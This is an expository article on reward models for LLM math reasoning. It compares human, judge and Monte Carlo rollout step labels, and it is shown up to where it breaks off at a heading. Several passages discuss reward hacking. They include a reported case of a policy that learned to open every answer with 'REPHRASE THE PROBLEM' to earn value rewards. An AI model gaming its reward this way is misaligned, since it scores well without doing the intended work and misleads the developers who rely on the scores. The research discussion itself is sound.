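# Process and outcome reward models for LLM reasoning: errors in Monte Carlo step labels and how policies exploit them

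## Outcome rewards, process rewards and how they are used

Large language models usually solve a math problem by writing out steps that end in an answer. Developers score these solutions to pick the best of several attempts and to train the model that writes them, called the policy. The score is called a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step, given the problem and the steps so far.

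A PRM is useful because it scores each step. A twenty-step solution can fail at a single step, and a score on the final answer does not show which one. The training data is hard to produce because every step needs a label. Human annotators labeled the steps for the earliest PRMs. Most later PRMs learn from automatic labels, which are computed by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting the correct answers.

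### One wrong step

A cook buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 10 eggs. How many are left? Suppose the policy writes:

1. 3 × 12 = 36, so the cook has 36 eggs.
2. 36 − 10 = 24.
3. So 24 eggs are left.

The right answer is 26. An outcome reward gives the whole solution 0, and would do the same if the mistake were in step 1. A good PRM might return 0.98 for step 1 and 0.03 for step 2. Step 3 is harder to label because it follows from step 2 but is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels prefixes (the solution up to a given step) instead of isolated steps, so every prefix containing an error counts as wrong. In practice, the PRM's task is then to find the first error.

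A solution can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, which asks how many masks he uses every two days. The model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12, which is correct. The solution gets an outcome reward of 1, but a PRM should give the false step a low score.

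### What people mean by an outcome reward

The simplest outcome reward is a rule-based check, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute, and it is hard for a policy to earn the reward with a wrong final answer. However, the check needs the reference answer, so it can be used in training but not on a new problem whose answer nobody knows.

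A learned outcome reward model (ORM) fills that gap. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. Given a new problem and a solution, the model estimates the probability that the solution is correct. Because the training labels depend only on the final answer, the face-mask solution would count as a positive example, just as it would under the rule.

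People also apply ORMs to unfinished solutions, which makes the terminology less clear. Cobbe and colleagues trained their model to predict the eventual outcome after every token, and described the result as a value function. Uesato and colleagues did the same after every step. The score at step 2 estimates how often solutions that begin with the same two steps end in the right answer. Such an ORM returns one number per step, as a PRM does, although nobody has labelled the steps.

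Both kinds of model usually train on a cross-entropy loss. For an ORM, let $y$ be 1 if the solution counts as correct and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the model's score between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

A PRM has a label $y_t$ and a score $r_t$ for each of the $T$ steps, and the loss adds them up:

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

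The loss is large when the PRM is confidently wrong. A score of 0.03 on a step labelled 1 gives a loss of about 3.5, while a score of 0.98 gives about 0.02. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same loss for labels anywhere between 0 and 1, and also describes generative PRMs, which write a critique of the step before they score it. The formula doesn't specify what $y_t$ means, so the PRM learns to predict whatever the labelling procedure recorded.

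### Choosing among solutions

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N solutions to one problem, and the final answer comes from the solution that the reward model scores highest. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. A hybrid method adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

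With an ORM there is one score per solution and nothing more to decide. A PRM returns a list, and somebody has to choose how to turn the list into a number. The choice can change the winner, as three invented solutions show (the highest score in each column is in bold):

| Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.51** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
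| B: 0.99, 0.50, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.87 | **0.99** |
| C: eight steps of 0.90 each | **0.90** | 0.43 | **0.90** | 0.90 |

All four rules for combining step scores are in use. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, take the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. They note that it slightly penalises solutions with many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the minimum, so a solution is scored by its worst step. *FunPRM* (2026), which concerns code generation, takes the average. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) reports that using the last step's score worked best. The PRM in that work had learned to estimate the chance of eventually reaching a right answer, so its score at the last step estimates the same thing as an ORM's.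 When Lightman and colleagues compared the product and minimum directly, the product solved 78.2% of problems and the minimum 77.6%.

Beam search uses step scores while the solution is still being written. The policy generates several first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring few. The policy then generates several continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The results depend heavily on the quality of the scores. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared PRM scores with perplexity, a measure based on the probability the policy assigns to its own text. At a beam width of four, perplexity left one model's accuracy flat and lowered two others' by 5.4 and 3.9 points. With a PRM and the same search algorithm, all three models improved by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

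### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of well-rewarded solutions more probable and those of badly rewarded ones less so. The size of each push depends on the advantage, meaning how far the reward exceeded what one would have expected. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO) a separate network, often as large as the policy, learns to supply that expectation, and the algorithm clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one go. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the extra network. For each question the policy writes a group of solutions, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. With outcome rewards, every token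 of solution $i$ receives the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the egg problem, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The solution with the bad subtraction gets −1 throughout, including on the correct line 3 × 12 = 36. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of a solution earned its reward, and it is the main reason to use step rewards in training. Over many samples this mislabeling averages out, since correct first steps appear more often in solutions that succeed, but that takes a lot of samples when solutions are long and successes are rare.

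*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for process rewards. It normalises all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. If the PRM scores our three steps 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, in a group where step scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the normalised scores are +1, −2 and −2. The advantages are then −3 for step 1, −4 for step 2 and −2 for step 3. This is an improvement because the faulty step now gets the largest penalty, but the correct first step is still penalised for the steps after it. Because the formula sums scores, a solution can also get a larger total just by having more steps that score above average.

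### Step value and step correctness

What should a step's score measure? Two answers are current, and much of the dispute about PRMs comes down to the difference between them.

Step correctness is whether the step is logically and mathematically right. It does not depend on who continues the solution. Step value is the probability of reaching the correct answer from this step, and it belongs to a particular completer, the model that does the continuing. For a completer $c$:

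$$V_c(t) = \Pr(\,c \text{ reaches the correct answer} \mid \text{problem}, s_1, \dots, s_t\,)$$

A step's value doesn't always match its correctness. After "36 − 10 = 24", a completer may recheck the subtraction and answer 26. If it does this in seven of eight completions, the false step has a value of 0.875. A correct step can also have a low value. Lightman and colleagues show a trigonometry problem that their policy solved in 0.1% of attempts. An opening line that correctly restates this problem presumably leaves the chance of success near 0.1%. If eight completions start from that line, there is a more than 99% chance that all eight will fail.

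Papers differ on what a process reward model (PRM) should measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves the name PRM for models that judge the current step, and calls a predictor of future success a value model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges both usages and chooses correctness. Human labels can also mix correctness with future success. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for a step that either states something incorrect or has to be undone before the solution can succeed.

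### Spurious correlations and reward hacking

A reward model can score well on its training data by relying on spurious correlations, which are links between features of the text and the labels that do not come from correctness. For example, if confidently phrased steps happened to be labeled positive more often, a PRM could learn to reward confident phrasing.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits a weakness in the reward to score highly without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and prove that over all stochastic policies this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle, so the useful question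 is how readily real policies hack it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, under which hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This is stricter than everyday usage because it excludes a policy whose PRM scores climb while its accuracy stays flat, which most people would call reward hacking.

Showing that label errors cause reward hacking requires its own evidence, because either can occur without the other. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* found that plain best-of-N was enough to exploit a PRM trained on human labels. The suspected cause was a mismatch between the solutions in the dataset, which GPT-4 had written, and those of the PaLM 2 models used in the paper.

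### Two studies with human labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind first compared outcome and process supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. They measured the share of wrong final answers and the trace error, which is the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step. A policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions, with majority voting over 96 samples, had 22.3% wrong answers and 11.4% trace error. Using an ORM for selection reduced these to 14.8% and 4.4%, and using a PRM reduced them to 14.1% and 3.5%.

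The PRM's lead over the ORM is too small to rely on. Annotators disagreed so much that the PRM's trace error could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, and the PRM also started from the ORM's parameters. Surprisingly, the ORM's scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. It seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. A policy trained directly on final answers, with no human-written solutions beyond a handful in its prompt, got 23.5% of answers wrong, about the same as the fine-tuned policy, but had a higher trace error, at 19.8%.

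Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model (GPT-4), a harder set of competition problems (MATH) and far more labels. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but poor or subtly misleading. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions are wrong because the team deliberately kept sending annotators the wrong-answer solutions that its current PRM rated highest. On 500 held-out problems with 1,860 solutions each, the PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2%, the ORM for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%.

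Those two reward models were trained on different data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the kind of supervision alone. A smaller experiment removed this difference by using the large PRM in place of human annotators to label the same solutions, either step by step or as wholes. Reward models trained on the step labels did better at every dataset size. The experiment could also reconcile the two studies, because a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and Uesato and colleagues had compared roughly those amounts. However, Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy against their PRM, so their evidence covers only selection among solutions. Few other groups could match the human labelling it required.

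### ProcessBench

Best-of-N accuracy tests a PRM only indirectly, since a solution with a wrong step and a right answer counts as a success. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs directly, using 3,400 solutions to problems that range from GSM8K to Olympiad level. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models generated the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest wrong step in each, and the team kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the candidate solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many cases on which experts disagree.

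A PRM has to name the first wrong step or declare the solution sound. To get a verdict from a list of scores one needs a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, takes the first step that scores below 0.5. The headline figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with an error and the accuracy on fully correct ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{error}} \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{error}} + \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}$$

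A model that marks every solution correct scores 100% on correct solutions and 0% on faulty ones, so its F1 is 0. A model that scores 90% on correct solutions and 30% on faulty ones has an F1 of 45%, below the arithmetic mean of 60%.

The ProcessBench annotations also bear on the warning from Uesato and colleagues. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better, but the share rose with difficulty for all of them. A right answer is good evidence of right steps on grade-school problems, but not on the hardest set. ProcessBench measures step correctness, but some PRMs are trained to predict step value instead. Its solutions are also fixed, and the models that wrote them were not optimized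 against the PRM being tested. A high F1 therefore does not guarantee that a PRM's scores will stay reliable when a policy is trained on them.

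## The case for step rewards estimated from rollouts

Supporters of automatic step labels argue that human annotation is expensive. Human labels are also tied to the model that wrote the solutions. Wang and colleagues, who built Math-Shepherd, suspect that PRM800K is a poor match for the open models they used because its solutions came from GPT-4. A team using automatic labels can generate new ones whenever the policy changes.

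Reasoning serves to reach a sound conclusion, so Wang and colleagues define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is the step value of the previous section. This definition lets them label steps without human annotators. A program can easily check the final answers of completions from a step, called rollouts, and the share that are correct estimates the step's quality.

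Some labels will be wrong, because step value and step correctness can differ. Wang and colleagues concede this but reply that outcome labels are also noisy and still train useful ORMs. A model trained with cross-entropy does best by predicting the average label for steps of a given kind, so random errors largely cancel in a big dataset, but systematic errors remain. Lightman and colleagues had already found evidence that systematic errors hurt training. An ORM trained on their large PRM's judgments of whole solutions was noticeably better than one trained on final-answer checks. They attributed the difference to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

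### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

Wang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, then sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model. They removed duplicates and labelled the steps with a completer. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions.

For each step, the completer receives the problem and the solution so far, and writes N = 8 continuations that each run to a final answer. A program compares the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the reference answer $a^*$. There are two ways to turn the result into a label:

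$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The soft label equals the step value $V_c(t)$ on average. The hard label is more generous, since it is 0 only if all N rollouts fail:

$$\Pr(y_t^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1 - V_c(t))^N$$

If the completer succeeds from a step 10% of the time, the soft label averages 0.1, but with eight rollouts the hard label has a 57% chance of being 1.

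The procedure yielded about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because they could use one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential" and apply ordinary language-model training without altering the model.

### One solution worked through

A school buys 4 boxes of 30 pencils. It gives 45 pencils to one class and divides the rest equally among five others. How many does each of the five get? The right answer is 15, and a policy writes:

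1. The school buys 4 boxes of 30 pencils.
2. 4 × 30 = 120.
3. 120 − 45 = 85.
4. 85 ÷ 5 = 17.
5. Each class gets 17 pencils.

The subtraction in step 3 is wrong. Suppose the completer's rollouts turn out as follows:

| Prefix | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Prefix correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 5 | 0.625 | – | – |
| Up to step 1 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 | Yes |
| Up to step 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
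| Up to step 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | No |
| Up to step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Up to step 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

After step 3, one rollout corrected the bad subtraction. That single success gives the step a hard label of 1, so the hard labels put the first error at step 4. The soft label locates the error better here because it drops sharply at step 3. Step 5 already contains an answer and needs no rollouts, so labelling the other four steps took 32 rollouts. Labelling 440,000 solutions of this length would take about 14 million.

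### Results with Math-Shepherd

To test selection, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out.

| Policy and test set | Majority voting | ORM | Math-Shepherd PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
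| LLemma-34B, GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| LLemma-34B, MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM leads in every row, and by more on the harder problems, though the scores come from 2023 models. Both reward models were trained on the same sampled solutions, which removes the main confound in the comparison by Lightman and colleagues. But the PRM's labels took more compute, because each one drew on eight extra completions, while the ORM had one label per solution. An ORM trained on those completions as well might have closed part of the gap.

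With LLaMA2-70B as the policy, the Math-Shepherd PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the policy's solutions and the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, and to their own dataset being four times larger. The result is therefore not evidence that rollout labels are more accurate than human ones, and in later tests human labels were better at locating errors.

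They then trained policies with what they call step-by-step PPO, which gives the PRM's score as a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM, which gives a reward only at the last token, reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step-by-step PPO also beat PPO with an ORM on LLaMA2-7B, by 73.2% to 70.8% on GSM8K and 21.6% to 20.8% on MATH. The outcome reward in these runs came from a learned model. Wang and colleagues report no run with a program that checks the final answer, the baseline that advocates of outcome rewards would ask for.

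Before PPO, selecting Mistral-7B's solutions with the PRM alone was more accurate on MATH than majority voting, at 37.3% to 35.1%. After PPO it was less accurate, at 41.1% to 42.3%, though it kept a one-point lead on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy. The policy could also have learned to exploit the PRM, which could produce the same pattern. However, the ORM, which was not used to train this policy, also fell behind voting on MATH, at 41.3%, and this fits Wang and colleagues' explanation somewhat better than exploitation.

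### How accurate the labels were

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand to check the automatic labels. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because each one gives the completer another chance to recover from a wrong step. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels with more rollouts. PRMs trained on either kind still performed about equally well, which is modest evidence that this much label noise does little harm to a PRM.

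The 86% figure is easy to overinterpret. It comes from a sample of 160 steps, which leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the sample contained no MATH problems. The completer was also ten times the size of LLemma-7B, which labelled the actual training data. A 13-billion-parameter completer reached 85%, but smaller completers did worse when Wang and colleagues measured the cross-entropy between rollout labels and human labels. So did a 70B completer whose fine-tuning data left out the audited questions. The researchers infer that a completer should ideally have seen the problems in advance, which is a difficult condition to meet when labelling new ones. In their list of limitations, they call the effect of label noise on the PRM "still undetermined".

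### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Running rollouts at every step takes a lot of compute, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists among the method's limitations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the compute with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. Since a PRM needs labels only up to the first error, OmegaPRM finds that error by binary search. The completer runs $k$ rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step remains. For a solution of $M$ steps, the number of rollouts falls from $kM$ to roughly $k \log_2 M$, or from 128 to 32 when there are 16 steps and eight rollouts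 per check.

In the pencil solution, the search first checks after step 3. One rollout succeeds from there, so the search moves on to the later steps. It checks next after step 4, where no rollout succeeds, so it places the error in step 4. The search saves compute by using two checks instead of four, but it makes the same mistake as the hard labels.

OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. It stores them as branches of a tree, and a branch that ends in a wrong answer can become the next solution to search. The algorithm prefers wrong answers that grew out of promising prefixes, because the policy should have been able to avoid those mistakes. If $\text{MC}(s)$ is the share of rollouts from prefix $s$ that succeed, a rollout $r$ has the priority

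$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1 - \text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

plus a bonus for prefixes that the search has rarely visited. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, $\beta$ to 0.9 and $L$ to 500 tokens. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens then scores 0.76 if it starts from a prefix with 75% success, and 0.54 if it starts from one with 25%.

With the same compute, labelling every step produced 200,000 data points and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Binary search saves only about a factor of four on a solution of 16 pieces, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Labels from one tree share their opening steps, so they are less varied than the same number of independent labels would be. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million of the 15 million data points. They also dropped every problem that the model always or never solved in 32 attempts, since wrong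 steps are likely to be labelled correct when the model always solves the problem, and correct steps are labelled wrong when it never does.

Luo and colleagues tested the PRM by sampling 64 solutions per problem and weighting each vote by the PRM's score. Gemini Pro solved 69.4% of the 500 MATH problems when the PRM was trained on OmegaPRM labels, 67.6% with PRM800K and 67.2% with Math-Shepherd's data. Their abstract reports a rise from 51% to 69.4%, but unweighted majority voting already reached 67.2%. The choice between soft and hard labels mattered more than it had for Wang and colleagues. On a small test set of steps, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% correctly, and one trained on hard labels 63.3%. Luo and colleagues also leave open how much the noise in the labels harms the PRM.

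### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, gave the position its strongest later form. They began with a disappointing record: as rewards in reinforcement learning, automatically labelled PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. In their view, the mistake was to reward the step value itself, which depends heavily on everything that came before the step. Step 1 of the pencil solution copies a sentence from the problem and earns 0.625, because the problem was fairly easy to begin with. Setlur and colleagues reward the change in value instead:

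$$A_\mu(t) = V_\mu(t) - V_\mu(t-1)$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, a completer separate from the policy, and the quantity is the step's advantage under the prover. With the completer in the table as the prover, the five steps get rewards of 0, +0.125, −0.625, −0.125 and 0. The copied sentence gets no reward, and the bad subtraction gets most of the penalty. A difference between two estimates is noisier than either estimate, and with eight rollouts the +0.125 for step 2 could easily be due to chance. Setlur and colleagues used 20 rollouts per step.

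They also disagree openly with the view that a step reward should measure correctness. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so they judge a reward by whether it leads to more right answers. Progress is an addition to the outcome reward. For a policy $\pi$ and a weight $\alpha$, the effective reward of a step is

$$V_\pi(t) + \alpha A_\mu(t)$$

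Suppose a beam search has room for one more partial solution. One candidate's last step lowered its value from 0.60 to 0.55, while another's raised its value from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value keeps the first. If we use the same values for the prover and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, the effective rewards are 0.525 and 0.60, so the search keeps the second.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, supply a theoretical argument for rewarding progress. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward without changing which policy is best. For a written solution of $T$ steps the reason is short, because the changes add up to

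$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_\mu(t) = V_\mu(T) - V_\mu(0)$$

The first term is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second depends only on the problem. Maximising total progress is therefore the same as maximising right answers. The pencil solution's total progress is −0.625. Its raw values add up to 1.5 despite the wrong answer. Restating the question once more would raise that sum but not the total progress.

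Jia and colleagues also construct a case in which the best policy under value rewards falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 1/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their guarantee for progress rewards still holds with some estimation error, but the possible loss grows with the number of steps and with how much the new policy's steps differ from those used to fit the reward.

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's value instead of the change in that value, the policy learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there. A capable prover can solve a problem after it has been rephrased, so even a value estimate with no noise would have rewarded that step.

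### Why the prover should differ from the policy

Using the policy as its own prover ($\mu = \pi$) adds nothing in reinforcement learning. Subtracting a number that depends only on the earlier steps leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, so the effective reward produces an average update in the same direction as the outcome reward alone, only larger.

A very strong prover does not help either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere, and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere. In both cases the changes are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues show this with provers that make K attempts and keep the best. Given a perfect selector, such a prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - V_\pi)^K$, the same expression as for a hard label with K rollouts. Suppose the policy succeeds 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a bad one:

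| Prover | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (K = 1) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises with the variance of $A_\mu$ across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover and policy rank those steps in opposite ways. The theorem assumes exact values, which are not available in practice. A weak prover can in principle improve a strong policy, because the theorem does not require the prover to be the stronger model.

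### Evidence for progress rewards

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Beam search with the effective reward was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM for the same compute budget. The reduction in compute is less clear. The abstract gives 1.5 to 5 times, while the results section gives 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. This comparison also changes both the search method and the reward. Beam search with the effective reward used an eighth of the compute of beam search on plain step values, which is better evidence for rewarding progress. As the theory predicts, a best-of-4 prover beat best-of-2 and best-of-32 for the smallest model, and the 27B policy did better with the 9B model as its prover than with the 27B model.

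In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the 2B policy and 15% for the 9B policy. The lead over training on outcomes alone was more than 7% according to the results section and more than 6% according to the abstract. Training also needed five to six times fewer samples. The 2B prover worked best for both policies, although both soon surpassed it. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration, because a useful step can earn a reward even in a solution that ends up wrong. The 2B policy trained on outcomes alone had come to produce less varied solutions. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning.

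With a small labelling budget, Setlur and colleagues got better results by covering more solutions with fewer rollouts each, even though this made the step labels noisier. Extra rollouts per step became worthwhile only with a larger budget. They still had no method for choosing a good prover as the policy changes, and errors in the trained reward model still limited the gains.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) made an independent comparison in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They labelled the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in several ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. Plain soft labels gave an average ProcessBench F1 of 27.7, and adding a progress term raised it to 36.6. Best-of-8 accuracy on MATH rose from 45.4% to 47.2%. The progress labels took 2.38 times as many generated tokens. But on the MATH part of ProcessBench,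 the two PRMs ranked correct steps above incorrect ones about equally well (area under the ROC curve of 0.757 with progress and 0.759 without). Part of the gain in F1 may therefore come from where the scores fall relative to the cut-off.

Lee and colleagues also tried labels that need no rollouts. These measure how much a step raises a model's probability of the right answer relative to several wrong ones. The resulting PRM reached an F1 of 34.6, close to that of the progress labels, using 2% of the tokens that plain rollout labels required. For finding errors, measuring the change a step brings may therefore matter more than using rollouts to measure it. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so their results don't show whether the same holds for policy training.

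## The case that rollout labels measure the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues called a step good if a completer was likely to reach the right answer from it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, applied that method to more data, got disappointing results and rejected the definition. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they argue that a step is correct or incorrect as soon as the policy has written it, whereas a rollout label is a forecast of what a completer will do afterwards. They conclude that a PRM trained on rollout labels is a value model, and that this limits how well it can find errors.

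Completers sometimes repair false steps and sometimes fail from correct ones, and running more rollouts removes neither error. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench on the same team, add that the labels depend heavily on the completer, so they may be of little use for judging steps that another model wrote. Even people who want to keep rollout labels accept much of this. *SCAN* (2025), which proposes a way to clean such labels, describes the resulting PRM as estimating only the completer's potential.

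### Rollouts, a judge model and human annotators

The Qwen team started with about 500,000 problems and sampled six to eight solutions to each from its own 7B and 72B math models. It ran eight rollouts from every step and dropped all steps after the first one labelled wrong. The resulting PRMs chose answers slightly less accurately than majority voting. They were also much worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

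To test whether the labels were to blame, Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from different sources. One PRM learned from 860,000 solutions with rollout labels. Another learned from the same solutions with labels from LLM-as-a-judge, a method in which a general language model, here Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is prompted to recheck each step and stop at the first error. Two more learned from public data, one from PRM800K and the other from the rollout labels of Math-Shepherd. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy. The last column covers the ProcessBench solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step, and gives the share in which the PRM found the error.

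| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 | 3.8% |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 | 22.2% |
| Judge model (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 | 26.2% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 38.2% |

The judge's labels gave an F1 6.4 points higher than the rollout labels did, and this is the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. Human labels gave a still higher F1 with less than a third of the data, but they cover different problems and solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

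Rollout labels do worse relative to human and judge labels as problems get harder. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, rollout labels gave the best F1, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. On OlympiadBench they gave 19.4, against 50.7 for human labels and 39.4 for the judge. The two PRMs trained on rollouts also failed there in different ways. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 93.8% of the sound solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors. The one trained on Qwen data accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions and located only 12.7% of the errors. The second pattern is what one would expect if the labels forecast whether the completer will succeed, since a completer often fails on an Olympiad problem even when every step so far is right.

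A defender of value models could object that ProcessBench measures correctness, so even a model that forecast success perfectly would lose marks on it. Part of the deficit may also come from the fixed threshold, because a correct step on a very hard problem deserves a low value and is then counted as an error. The results show that rollout labels are a poor way to train a model to find errors in solutions to hard problems, but not that the PRMs forecast success badly.

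### Why best-of-8 gives a different ranking

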